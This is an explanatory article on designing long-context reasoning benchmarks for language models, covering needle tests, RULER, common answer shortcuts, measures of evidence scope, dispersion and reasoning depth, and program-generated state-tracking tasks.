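# How to build long-context reasoning benchmarks that resist shortcut answers

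## What long-context benchmarks test and how models get around them

Researchers use long-context benchmarks to compare how well language models answer questions about very long texts, such as novels, court files, computer code or the output of a text-generating program. A model receives a text and a question together, and its score is the share of questions it answers correctly. In a long-context *reasoning* benchmark, a reader must work out each answer from several parts of the text. Such a benchmark is hard to build, mainly because models often reach the right answer some other way.

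Researchers measure text length in tokens, the units into which a model splits its input. A short common word is usually one token, and a rarer word is several. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, puts the first Harry Potter book at about 100,000 tokens and the full United States tax code at roughly three million. Models split text differently, so the same text can have different token counts. In *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), inputs of 512,000 tokens by one open model's count often came to more than 600,000 for commercial models.

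A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, counting both input and output. GPT-2 had a window of 1,024 tokens in 2019, and the limit doubled with each generation through GPT-4 before jumping to the 100,000 range with GPT-4 Turbo. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* takes up to 922,000 tokens of input within a window of 1,050,000, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) has a window of one million, or about 2,500 pages. Mai and Attia note in *HELM Long Context*, a public leaderboard, that a model that accepts a long input may not use it well. Long-context benchmarks measure how well models use the input they accept.

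### Finding a fact and reasoning over several

Suppose a model receives twelve years of papers from an invented harbor office, about 400,000 tokens of letters, minutes and staff notices, and must say who ran the north warehouse on the day the *Marigold* docked. The answer is Ferris, but no single page contains it. A letter from the harbor master mentions that the *Marigold* docked the day after the 1987 regatta. The committee's minutes date that regatta to 14 June. A staff notice puts Ferris in charge of the north warehouse from 10 June, in place of Dunn. The model has to find the regatta's date, add a day, and work out who was in charge on 15 June.

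The question, the papers and the correct answer make up one *item*. The letter, the minutes and the notice about Ferris are its *evidence*, the passages that a reader needs to work out the answer. Another notice, replacing Ferris with Pell on 1 July, is a *distractor*, a passage that resembles the evidence but does not support the correct answer. The *answer key* lists the answers that count as correct, here only "Ferris".

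An easier question about the same papers is when Pell took over the north warehouse. One notice contains the date, so the model only has to find it. Researchers call this retrieval or recall. *LEAPS* (Yen et al.) contrasts it with *state tracking*, which means working out the current value of something after a long series of changes. An example is naming the person in charge of the warehouse after it has changed hands forty times and some of the notices have cancelled earlier ones.

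A question can draw on several passages and still test only whether a model can find them. To list the dates on which Dunn, Ferris and Pell started, a reader needs three notices but can look up each one separately. *Long-context Language Models Fail in Basic Retrieval Tasks Without Sufficient Reasoning Steps* (2024) argues that a task in *NeedleBench* (2024), a benchmark that hides facts in long texts, is not difficult because it breaks down into separate look-ups, even though it requires several facts. In the *Marigold* question the steps depend on each other, because nobody can tell which staff notice matters without knowing the regatta's date. Even dependent steps can be easy, though, since a model that writes out its work can take them one look-up at a time.

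The blog post *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability* divides any long-context task into deciding which parts of the input matter and then using them. Its main criticism is that many benchmarks make only the first stage hard, by padding a simple task with irrelevant text.

### The needle-in-a-haystack test and RULER

The best-known long-context test, the needle-in-a-haystack test that Greg Kamradt published in 2023, measures only whether a model can find a piece of information. The tester inserts one sentence, the needle, at a chosen depth in a long stretch of unrelated prose, the haystack, which is typically made up of essays by the investor Paul Graham. A question that only the needle answers comes at the end. In *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the needle gives a "special magic number" such as 12345, and the question is what that number is. The tester varies the length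 of the haystack and the depth of the needle, and plots the scores as a grid.

The needle test is inexpensive, works at any length and gives the tester full control over where the evidence sits. It also shows engineers whether a model can access every part of its context window, which a model trained only on short texts may not be able to do. But the best models soon scored close to the maximum at every length and position, so the test no longer told them apart. This is called *saturation*. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested 59 models and found that most had perfect needle scores. Those scores did not reliably predict how the models did on work closer to real use, such as summarizing long documents or answering with citations.

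RULER, which Hsieh and colleagues at NVIDIA released in 2024, tried to extend the same kind of program-generated text. It has 13 tasks in four groups. Eight are needle tasks, including some where the model must return one of several needles and others where it must return all of them. One is a variable-tracking task, which scatters statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 through the text and asks the model to name every variable that holds 12345. Two are aggregation tasks, which ask for the most common words in a long list. The last two hide the paragraphs that answer an ordinary reading question among other paragraphs from the same collection.

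Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models on inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples for each task and length. Almost all were nearly perfect on the plain needle test, but almost all dropped sharply on RULER as the input grew. The researchers set the pass mark at the score that Llama2-7B, a small open model, reached at 4,000 tokens. Every model had an advertised window of at least 32,000 tokens, but only half passed at that length.

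That result no longer holds. In 2026, Sandlund ran GPT-5.4, by then no longer OpenAI's newest model, on RULER, with 65 questions at each input length. The model averaged 95.4% at both 10,000 and 320,000 tokens, and Sandlund describes the benchmark as largely saturated for leading models. In *LEAPS*, Yen and colleagues found the same of recall tasks generally, at 512,000 tokens. Sandlund also tested GPT-5.4 on the newer benchmark OOLONG, where a model must classify many short entries and then count or compare them. Its score fell from 71.8% at 10,000 tokens to 47.9% at 320,000. Length still hurts strong models when the task requires more than finding information. RULER is still useful for checking new model designs, since a more efficient way of processing long inputs may leave a model unable to access parts of them.

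### Six shortcuts

A *shortcut* is any way of reaching the correct answer without doing the reading or reasoning the builder meant the item to test. Six shortcuts are common.

A model may answer from what it learned in training instead of from the document. If a document is about the *Titanic* and the question asks when the ship left Southampton, a model could answer 10 April 1912 without reading a page. Hsieh and colleagues saw several models rely more on knowledge from training as the input grew longer, and long inputs are where these benchmarks most need to test reading. Random content prevents this shortcut. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), each needle is a new code of five random characters, so a model can't have learned it in training. The shortcut is harder to prevent with real novels. Mai and Attia report that ∞Bench, a benchmark partly about novels, replaces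 the names of the main characters, but a model may still recognize a famous plot.

When the question and the evidence share vocabulary, a model can find the answer by *matching the question's words to a passage*. If one letter contained the sentence "Ferris ran the north warehouse when the *Marigold* docked", a search for the question's words would find it without any understanding of the text. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) reports a trial of 240 RULER-style questions on three mid-sized open models. On average, the models gave the exact answer 68.3% of the time with the whole input and 82.6% of the time with only the three passages that a word search ranked highest. Part of the gap came from badly formatted answers on the longer inputs, but the word search had evidently found most of what the questions required.

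NoLiMa, a later variant of the needle test, removes most of the words that the question shares with the needle. In one item, the needle is a sentence placing a character called Yuki next door to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden, so the model must know that the opera house is in Dresden. Rewording alone does not make a task hard. *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability* describes a task in which the question paraphrased one sentence of a long document and the model had to return the next sentence. The model still only had to compare each sentence with the question, which models do very well.

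A model may need only one passage to answer an item that the builder based on three. If no other paper named anyone in charge of the north warehouse, the notice about Ferris would settle the *Marigold* question alone, and the letter and the minutes would be unnecessary. *Using one passage where several were intended* is easy to overlook because the item still appears to require all of them. RULER takes some of its reading questions from HotPotQA, a collection of questions written to span more than one passage. Writing questions this way does not establish that a model used every passage, and the answer alone does not show whether it did.

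Models can also use *cues from the answer options or from inserted text that does not fit its surroundings*. If the options are "Ferris", "14 June", "the *Marigold*" and "the south quay", a model can answer a "who" question by picking the only person. In the needle test, a sentence about a magic number stands out in an essay on startups even without the question. OpenAI's MRCR benchmark reduces this contrast. It uses long artificial conversations that contain several identical requests, such as for a poem about tapirs, and the model must reproduce the second or third poem. One model wrote all the replies, so the target reads like the text around it. In RULER's hardest needle task, the haystack consists entirely of other needles.

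Guessing works better than benchmark builders expect. The *guess rate* is the probability that a model that knows nothing about an item answers it correctly. If only Dunn, Ferris and Pell ever ran the north warehouse, a model that picks one of their names at random will be right one time in three. The guess rate can be high even when a question lists no answer options. For *LEAPS*, Yen and colleagues wrote a task in which coins enter, leave and move among many piles, and the model must give the final count for a few of them. In the first version, gains and losses were equally likely, so most piles ended close to their starting count, and repeating that count was a very good guess. The researchers then gave each pile its own odds of gaining a coin, which spread out the final counts. They also publish the score of the naive guess next to the models' scores. On this task and two others like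 it, leading models were often no better than such a guess.

Finally, a model with tools may *run a search or a program in place of reading*. It can search the harbor papers for "Marigold", "regatta" and "north warehouse" and open three pages out of a thousand. A few lines of code would solve RULER's word-counting tasks. Sandlund trained a small open model that could see at most 8,000 tokens at once and had two tools, one to read a slice of the document and one to start a fresh copy of itself, with the same limit, on part of the job. It answered every needle question correctly at every length up to 320,000 tokens, so a perfect needle score from such a system is no evidence of a long working memory. On the task of finding the ten most common words, however, the same system fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000. Whether tool use is a shortcut depends on what the builder wants to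 measure. Sandlund set out to teach a model to divide up its reading, while Yen and colleagues told models not to rely on code in the state-tracking tasks of *LEAPS* because they wanted to know what the models could do unaided.

### Why a correct answer can mislead

The benchmark gives the answer "Ferris" the same credit whether the model traced the dates or picked one of three names. The score can therefore mislead anyone who uses it to predict how the model will do on other long documents, where the shortcut may not be available.

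If a model properly works out a share *r* of the items, and shortcuts give it the right answer on a share *g* of the rest, its score is *r* + (1 − *r*)*g*. On a benchmark of four-option questions about well-known books, a model that works out 60% of the items and guesses the rest scores 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%. A second model works out only 40%, but its memory of the books helps it answer half of the rest correctly, so it scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, also 70%. On documents that neither model has seen before, the first still scores 70% and the second drops to 55%.

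Remembered answers also distort comparisons between context lengths. A model can recall an answer as well with a million tokens of input as with ten thousand, so scores on a benchmark full of such items stay flat as length grows, and the model appears to cope well with long inputs. Easy items have the same effect. GPT-5.4's RULER scores alone would suggest that it handles 320,000 tokens as well as 10,000, but its OOLONG scores contradict that.

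A builder therefore starts by specifying which passages a question must require, how far apart they are, and how many interdependent steps the question takes. The builder then makes the documents and questions, either with a program or from real texts. Next, the builder tests each question for shortcuts, for instance by asking it without the documents, and decides whether models may search or run code. After checking that each answer is correct and the only correct one, the builder sets the difficulty so that strong models get different scores.

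## Deciding what a question must demand

A benchmark builder who quantifies what each question demands can compare questions and later check whether a model had to meet those demands to answer.

Suppose the input is four annual reports from an invented firm, covering 2021 to 2024, at 30,000 tokens each. The question is "In which year did the unit renamed in 2022 first outsell the unit whose head resigned in 2023?", and the answer is 2023. Each report has one table with the sales of every unit. The question names neither unit, so a reader also needs the two short notices that supply the names to know which two rows to compare.

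| Passage | Report | Starts at token | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales table | 2021 | 20,000 | 400 |
| Notice of the renaming | 2022 | 41,000 | 200 |
| Sales table | 2022 | 50,000 | 400 |
| Notice of the resignation | 2023 | 74,000 | 200 |
| Sales table | 2023 | 80,000 | 400 |
| Sales table | 2024 | 110,000 | 400 |

### Scope, dispersion and depth

In *Beyond Context Length* (October 2026), Qin, Barker and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh give formulas for three properties of a long-context question. They tested the formulas on LURCH, a benchmark published with them.

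*Evidence scope* is the share of the input's tokens that are evidence. If *L* is the length of the input and *S* is the total length of the evidence, then

scope = *S* / *L*.

The four tables and two notices come to 2,000 tokens, so the scope of the annual-report question is 2,000 / 120,000, or 1.67%.

*Evidence dispersion* is the share of the non-evidence text that lies between the first and the last piece of evidence. If *H* is the distance from the start of the first piece to the end of the last, then

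dispersion = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*).

The first table starts at token 20,000 and the last ends at token 110,400, so *H* is 90,400. Of those tokens, 88,400 are not evidence. The whole input has 118,000 non-evidence tokens, so the dispersion is 88,400/118,000, or 0.75. Evidence in a single block has a dispersion of 0, and evidence that starts with the first token of the input and ends with the last has a dispersion of 1.

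*Reasoning depth* is the number of steps on the longest chain of dependent steps from evidence to answer. To find it, the researchers draw the derivation as a graph in which each node is one operation, such as a look-up or a comparison, and each arrow leads to an operation that uses the result. Look-ups that don't depend on each other sit side by side and add no depth. One of their examples asks which of two films came out first. A reader looks up both years and then compares them, so the depth is two. The annual-report question has a depth of four:

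1. Look up the name of the renamed unit and the name of the unit whose head resigned.
2. Look up the sales of those two units in each table.
3. Compare the two figures for each year.
4. Pick the earliest year in which the renamed unit is ahead.

A fifth annual report would add look-ups and another comparison, but the depth would stay at four. Depth doesn't measure total work or the difficulty of any single step.

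This question is demanding by the standards of LURCH, where the median scope is 0.66% and 35% of the questions have a depth of one. Among LURCH questions with evidence in more than one place, the median dispersion is 0.39.

### What the numbers leave out

In their position paper *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) objected that researchers grouped very different tasks together because the inputs were equally long. They proposed describing a task by its scope, the smallest amount of information needed to solve it, and its dispersion, how hard that information is to find. Counting the syllables in a document has a large scope because the reader needs the whole document, but low dispersion because there is nothing to search for. They deliberately gave no formula for either property and placed existing benchmarks on the two scales by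 judgment, rating few of them high on both.

Their idea of dispersion includes more than distance, because they also counted information as harder to find when the wording obscures it or the document states it in fewer places. The formula from Qin and colleagues measures only how far the evidence is spread out. The annual-report question has a dispersion of 0.75 whether the 2022 report announces the renaming in a headline or mentions it in a footnote about new signs. Repetition can matter even more, since many real annual reports include a table of several years' sales. If the 2024 report had one, that single table could replace four, and the question would be much less demanding than its scores indicate. The removal test, which deletes one piece of evidence at a time and asks the question again, catches such cases. It also shortens the list of evidence in this example, because some relevant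 passages aren't necessary.

The dispersion formula also depends only on where the first piece of evidence starts and where the last one ends. If the builder moved both notices and the 2022 and 2023 tables right next to the 2024 table, dispersion would still be 0.75, although five of the six passages would now sit together. *DocScope* (2026), a long-document benchmark, can distinguish these layouts because its analysis counts the clusters of evidence pages and measures the largest gap between neighboring clusters. Accuracy fell substantially as the gaps widened and the number of clusters grew, and fell less regularly as the number of evidence pages grew.

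Padding also changes scope and dispersion, even though the evidence and the reasoning stay the same. Adding 120,000 tokens of unrelated text after the last report would halve scope to 0.83% and lower dispersion to 0.37. Adding them between the first and last tables instead would raise dispersion to 0.88. Goldman and colleagues meant scope as an amount, so a builder should record the number of evidence tokens as well as their share of the context.

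Calculating scope requires someone to mark the evidence. *ETHIC* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a measure called information coverage. The input is split into chunks of up to 512 tokens, and information coverage is the share of chunks that GPT-4o judges necessary to answer the question. The annual reports make 235 chunks and the evidence touches nine of them, so a perfect judge would report 3.8%. That is more than twice the scope, because a 400-token table that crosses a boundary counts as two whole chunks.

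A bigger problem is that GPT-4o judges each chunk separately. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it may reject a passage that matters only in combination with another. For example, the evidence for the harbor question about who ran the north warehouse when the *Marigold* docked includes committee minutes that give the date of a regatta. The question doesn't mention a regatta, so a judge who saw only the question and the minutes would probably mark the minutes as irrelevant. Information coverage is therefore least reliable for questions with dependent steps, which a reasoning benchmark needs most.

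The share of the input needed to answer a question is still a quick way to compare whole benchmarks. Lee and colleagues measured 9.6% for LooGLE, 14.4% for Loong, 16.5% for ∞Bench and 56.1% for ZeroSCROLLS. Their own benchmark, ETHIC, reaches 91%, with tasks such as listing every character in a book or reordering shuffled summaries of its sections. GPT-4o mini did consistently better on narrower questions they wrote about the same documents. But tasks like listing every character also require long answers, and every model tended to repeat itself while writing them. Lee and colleagues did not separate the difficulty of reading a lot from that of writing a lot. A builder who wants questions that draw on most of the input can avoid this problem by asking for a short answer, such as a count.

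### How well the three properties predict scores

Qin and colleagues used existing questions to test whether scope, dispersion and depth make questions harder. They started with 323,040 questions from 26 sources and kept 6,550 from 17, all in English and about real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They dropped every question that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without the documents. Where a source had marked the evidence, they used those marks. Otherwise Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out passages, and the researchers extended each one to the full paragraph or table. They kept the question only if Gemini 3.7 Flash then answered it correctly three times out of three from those passages alone.

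They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B, with three attempts per question. They then fitted a regression in which the expected score depends on the source of the question, the model, and four properties:

expected score = σ(source + model + *β*₁ length + *β*₂ scope + *β*₃ dispersion + *β*₄ depth).

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and each property enters as a logarithm. Because the equation has a term for each source and each model, a hard source or a weak model does not distort the estimates for the four properties. The researchers then calculated how much the predicted score changes when one property moves from the 25th to the 75th percentile within its source while the others stay fixed.

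| Property | Change in predicted score (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Context length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |

So scope and depth matter about as much as length, which most benchmarks treat as the main measure of difficulty. Going from a short input to a long one also lowered scores more when the evidence was spread out, by 2.01 points on questions with high dispersion and 1.13 points on questions with low dispersion. The drop was likewise larger for questions with high scope (1.64 points) than for those with low scope (0.75 points). It is unclear from the data whether length hurts deep questions more than shallow ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored slightly higher on longer inputs when dispersion was low and slightly lower when it was high.

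The demands add up. The 164 questions that were above their source's median on all three properties but extreme on none scored 5.4 points below average. Questions that were extreme on one property and not above the median on the others scored 2.8 points below average. The intervals around these two figures overlap, and Qin and colleagues call this part of the study exploratory.

These effects are small and may not be causal. The study is observational and didn't test the same question with its evidence more or less spread out, so dispersed questions may be harder for some other reason. Scope and dispersion also tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.55, which makes their effects harder to separate. Results differ between models, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1.55 points higher on questions with a larger scope. The three properties are also weak predictors for any single question. Adding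 them to a regression that already included the source, model and length reduced its prediction error by only 0.58%. Knowing which benchmark a question came from helped far more.

Models also did much of the annotation. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra each drew a reasoning graph for every question, and they agreed on the depth in 65.6% of cases. Two people then compared 40 pairs of graphs. One preferred Gemini's in 14 of the 20 pairs that differed in depth and GPT's in three, while the other mostly found both acceptable, so the researchers used Gemini's throughout. In the annual-report question, for example, an annotator who treats "find the first year in which one figure exceeds the other" as one operation would merge the last two steps and record a depth of three. A team that counts steps by hand needs a written rule for what one step is, although Qin and colleagues gave their annotators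 one and the models still disagreed on about a third of the questions.

The filter that checked the evidence probably weakened the results for depth. It removed questions that Gemini 3.7 Flash could not answer reliably even when given the evidence, and these probably included the ones that required the hardest reasoning. The remaining questions were fairly easy, with average scores ranging from 76% to 88% across seven groups that the researchers sorted by how demanding the questions were.

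### Does length alone make a question harder?

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that long inputs can substantially reduce accuracy even when the evidence is easy to find rather than scattered. They took short problems in math, coding, multiple-choice knowledge and simple sums, put the facts at the start of the input and the question at the end, and filled the space between with Paul Graham's essays. In a separate test, they asked the models to recite the problem word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy on those problems had fallen by 24.2%.

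Du and colleagues then tried to remove the distraction. First they replaced the essays with blank space, and scores still fell. Next they masked the filler, blocking the model from attending to it, so that only the distance between facts and question differed from the short problem. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama lost 21.1 points on the multiple-choice problems and Mistral-7B lost 11.8. They concluded that length itself lowers scores. The larger commercial models of the time did better. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 got every simple sum right with 30,000 tokens of blank space, though GPT-4o lost seven points on the math problems.

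*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reproduces the masking result on other models but disputes what it means. Masking leaves a long jump in the position numbers that models use to track word order, and models never see such jumps in training. In a retrieval test at 32,000 tokens, masked filler lowered the score by 46 points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it. On multiple-choice questions, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% with no filler. With 4,096 tokens of filler, it scored 57.5% when the filler was neutral text, 53.9% when it was masked text and 36.0% when it was blank space, even though blank space looks the most harmless.

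Irrelevant text can also change how a model reasons without confusing it. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models such as Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B typically wrote shorter reasoning when irrelevant text accompanied a math problem. A manual check of the reasoning from an older model, Qwen3-32B, found no misunderstandings. The model briefly noted that the extra text was irrelevant and moved on.

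Much of the evidence that length alone hurts performance comes from small or older models, and some of it comes from tests with filler that no real document contains. The effect on current leading models may be small. GPT-5.4's RULER scores, for example, were the same at 320,000 tokens as at 10,000. But length alone may still lower scores, so a score that falls as inputs grow does not prove that a model failed to find or combine the evidence. To separate the effect of length from these failures, a builder can keep the question and evidence fixed, lengthen the input with ordinary text of the same kind, and include a version with no filler.

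### Settings that a builder can change directly

A builder who generates text with a program can change one demand at a time, which shows cause and effect more clearly than a regression on existing questions. The effects measured this way are often much larger than those in LURCH.

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, give a model a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters in 128,000 tokens. In the main task, the model must find the one place where five neighboring strings are in alphabetical order. They then change one aspect of the task at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from three models at their high reasoning setting.

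| Version of the task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find five strings in order | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest run in order | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find five in order, with eight near-misses scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Find five in order, with the same near-misses close to the target | 98 | 70 | 64 |

The correct answer is the same run of strings whether the model must find five in order or the longest run. A model that has found five strings in order can stop, but it must check the entire list to be sure that a run is the longest. In Qin and colleagues' terms, requiring the longest run raises the scope from five strings to all 26,000. Small changes in wording also widen the scope of questions about the annual reports. "Did the renamed unit outsell the other one in 2023?" needs one table. Adding "first" makes the earlier years matter too,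 and "in how many years" requires every table.

A near-miss is a distractor, a run of five strings with one pair out of order. Eight scattered near-misses brought every model close to zero. When the eight sat next to the target, all three models did better than with no near-misses, by between one and 21 points. Jain and Velingker suspect that the cluster stood out from the random strings and showed the models where to look. If so, putting all the distractors beside the evidence may add a shortcut. In lists that the researchers made from real documents, scattered near-misses lowered scores much less. GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 49%.

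The formulas for scope, dispersion and depth don't include distractors. If the builder adds a notice about another unit renamed in 2021 and one about another head who resigned in 2022, the annual-report question becomes harder, but the three values barely change. A specification should therefore list the distractors separately, with their positions.

A question can also get harder when there are more items to search, even at the same token count. When Jain and Velingker shortened the strings to fit 60,000 into 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. The equivalent for the annual reports would be tables with 60 units instead of 12.

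Some of these failures may happen because the model runs out of room to reason. The researchers capped output at 16,000 tokens for most tests, and reaching that limit was the main cause of failure. When they raised the cap to 128,000, GPT-5.4's score on the basic task rose from 62% to 92%. Its scores on the harder versions also improved, but stayed below its score on the basic task. Benchmark builders should choose the output limit deliberately and publish it, because it can affect scores as much as question difficulty does.

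*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi et al., 2025) uses logic puzzles with three settings. Each puzzle lists a few people and their attributes, such as the color of their socks. A series of statements then changes the attributes, for example "The people wearing green socks listen to electronic music." The model must then give one person's final value for one attribute. This requires state tracking because the effect of each statement depends on everyone's attributes at that moment. The first setting, difficulty, sets the number of people, attributes and conditions. The second is the number of statements, from 20 to 250. The third is the percentage of statements that affect the person in the question. The rest are distractors that change other people's attributes.

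All 22 models that Kaiser and colleagues tested got worse as the number of statements grew. With 250 statements, only GPT-5 and o3, both OpenAI models from 2025, stayed above 50%. Most models did worst when between 25% and 50% of the statements were relevant and better at either extreme, probably because there is little to track when few statements are relevant and little to filter out when there are few distractors. A builder who assumes that more distractors always make a question harder could easily choose the wrong share of relevant statements.

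Each of these settings changes more than one thing. Raising the difficulty adds people, attributes and more complicated rules. Adding statements lengthens the input and also adds changes that the model must follow, so we can learn little from the result about the effect of filler. The token cap affected the scores here too. On 268 of 350 puzzles with 250 statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the limit of 32,000 tokens for input and output together.

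In a later conference poster, Kaiser and colleagues report that in 17 of the 22 models, difficulty and length together hurt performance more than the sum of their separate effects. They found no such interaction in GPT-5 and o3. In LURCH, the effects are roughly additive. A builder can't assume either pattern for a new model and has to test some combinations of difficulty and length.

### Varying position, filler and length separately

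The position of the relevant text in the input and the text surrounding it also affect difficulty, without changing scope, dispersion or depth. Dispersion measures how widely the evidence is spread, but not whether it is near the beginning, middle or end.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, checked how 11 well-known benchmarks control the position of relevant text. The needle-in-a-haystack test and RULER, which mostly test retrieval, vary it systematically. BABILong, which hides simple reasoning puzzles in long texts, controls position, but only as a secondary concern. LongReason compares only two arrangements, with the final question before or after the background text. ∞Bench controls position in some of its retrieval tasks. LongBench, SCROLLS, ZeroSCROLLS, L-Eval, LooGLE and 100-LongBench use documents as they come, without controlling position.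 None of the 11 varies position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks.

To see whether this matters, the researchers placed a grade-school math problem in the middle or at the end of an input of 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. The filler was other math problems with worked solutions, other math problems without them, or unrelated prose. They ran nine models on 50 problems in each condition.

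MiMo-v2-Flash, a Xiaomi model, shows why a benchmark needs more than one average score. With 64,000 tokens of input and worked solutions as filler, it solved 96% of problems placed at the end of the input and 8% of those placed in the middle. With unrelated prose of the same length, it did slightly better in the middle than at the end. At 8,000 tokens, the drop with worked solutions was only 12 points. A benchmark with only short inputs, only prose filler, or only problems at the end would have missed the failure. Newer models improved on only one kind of filler. At 64,000 tokens, three of the four newest stayed within six points of their end score when the filler was worked solutions, but all four dropped by 18 to 54 points when it was unsolved problems.

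These drops on the math test may partly reflect confusion about which problem to answer, rather than weaker reasoning, because the input contains dozens of unsolved problems. In the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a filler problem, compared with 22% at the end. When the researchers repeated the target problem at the end of an 8,000-token input, all nine models scored within four points of their score for problems placed at the end. Zhang and colleagues accept that confusion with the filler could explain part of the effect. A builder can rule it out by always putting the question at the end, clearly marked, and moving only the evidence.

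The annual reports make this easy because each one includes its year, so the builder can shuffle the four without changing the answer. All 24 possible orders have the same length, scope and depth, and dispersion varies only between 0.75 and 0.83 because every report has its table at the same point. Differences in score between the orders would then mostly reflect position. To vary length, the builder can add annual reports from other invented firms, as long as the question specifies the firm. To vary filler, the builder can replace those added reports with unrelated prose of the same length to see whether similar-looking tables make the question harder.

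The number of answers needed to test every combination grows quickly. Three positions, three lengths and three kinds of filler make 27 conditions, so asking 50 questions in each takes 1,350 answers per model. A score from 50 questions still has a margin of error of up to 14 points either way, so only large effects will show. Reducing the margin to five points takes almost 400 questions per condition. Using the same questions in every condition helps, because the builder can then compare a model's answers to each question across conditions.

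## Generating documents and answers by program

To measure the effects of position, length and filler separately, a builder needs dozens of versions of the same question, which a program can write much faster than a person. For the harbor office, the program could keep a table of who runs each warehouse, then repeatedly change a random entry and write a staff notice about the change. Once the notices reach the desired total length, the builder looks up the correct answer in the table.

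With this method, nobody has to read 400,000 tokens to write the answer key. The documents can be any length, because the program can always add another notice. The builder can also generate a new set after a model's training has ended, so the model can't have seen it. The main drawback is that hundreds of generated notices don't look much like real office documents, so a model's score on them may not predict its performance on real ones. Some builders accept this and generate everything, while others keep real text and generate only the questions and answers.

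### Four versions of one sequence

State tracking suits generated text well because a program can apply thousands of changes without error. For example, a document might start with x at 4 and y at 2, then give instructions to swap them, add 3 to x, set y to 7 and swap them again.

| Step | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2 |
| Swap x and y | 2 | 4 |
| Add 3 to x | 5 | 4 |
| Set y to 7 | 5 | 7 |
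| Swap x and y | 7 | 5 |

The result is x = 7 and y = 5. A reader who looks only for the last number written to y would wrongly answer 7. The correct answer, 5, does not appear in the instructions. The program computes it by moving y's starting value of 2 to x, adding 3, and moving the sum back to y.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) presents StateBench, a benchmark made of such sequences. Its four levels come from a 1960s algebraic theory and differ in what a new value can depend on.

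| Level | What an update does | Technical name |
|---|---|---|
| Write-once | Gives a variable a value that never changes | r-trivial |
| Overwriting | Replaces the value with a new constant | aperiodic |
| Self-updating | Changes the value by some amount, as in "add 3 to x" | soluble |
| Swapping | Moves values between variables | general finite |

The researchers' program generates a sequence at the swapping level and turns it into three easier versions. If they had written a separate set of problems for each level, one set might have been harder simply because it had more variables. For example, a short sequence might have x = 4 and y = 2, with values that wrap around after 9, so that 9 + 1 = 0.

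| Step | Swapping | Self-updating | Overwriting | Write-once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swap x and y | Add 8 to x, add 2 to y | Set x to 2, y to 4 | Set x to 4, y to 2 |
| 2 | Set y to 7 | Set y to 7 | Set y to 7 | Set y to 2 |
| 3 | Swap x and y | Add 5 to x, add 5 to y | Set x to 7, y to 2 | Set x to 4, y to 2 |
| Result | x = 7, y = 2 | x = 7, y = 2 | x = 7, y = 2 | x = 4, y = 2 |

To make the self-updating version, the program replaces each swapped value with an addition that gives the same result. For the overwriting version, it writes out the value itself. In the write-once version, every assignment repeats the variable's starting value, so no value changes. All four versions have the same variables and the same number of assignments in the same places, although some are longer because of their wording.

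The versions differ in how much of the problem a search can solve. At the overwriting level, finding the last assignment to y is enough. At the self-updating level, the reader must go back to the last constant and add up every change since then. At the swapping level, the reader must also work out which variable held the value at each point. The researchers measured this difference as the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final result. The median share was 8% at the two easier levels and about 75% at the two harder ones.

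The test set has sequences of 8 to 64,000 assignments and 2 to 16 variables. The longest inputs are close to a million tokens. Long sequences at the swapping level consist almost entirely of swaps, because the program includes at most 64 constant assignments. Each problem comes with the correct final state and four wrong ones, so a builder can use it as a multiple-choice question or ask for the answer directly.

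The researchers asked four recent models, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to write out the final state. All four did well at the write-once and overwriting levels, but their accuracy fell to chance at the self-updating and swapping levels once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which may stay above chance on longer inputs.

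The failures at the longest lengths are unsurprising, because a model that has read nearly a million tokens has little room left to write out each step. But an input of 10,000 tokens contains only about 700 assignments, few enough for a model to work through in writing. A model that can run code could solve any level with a short program.

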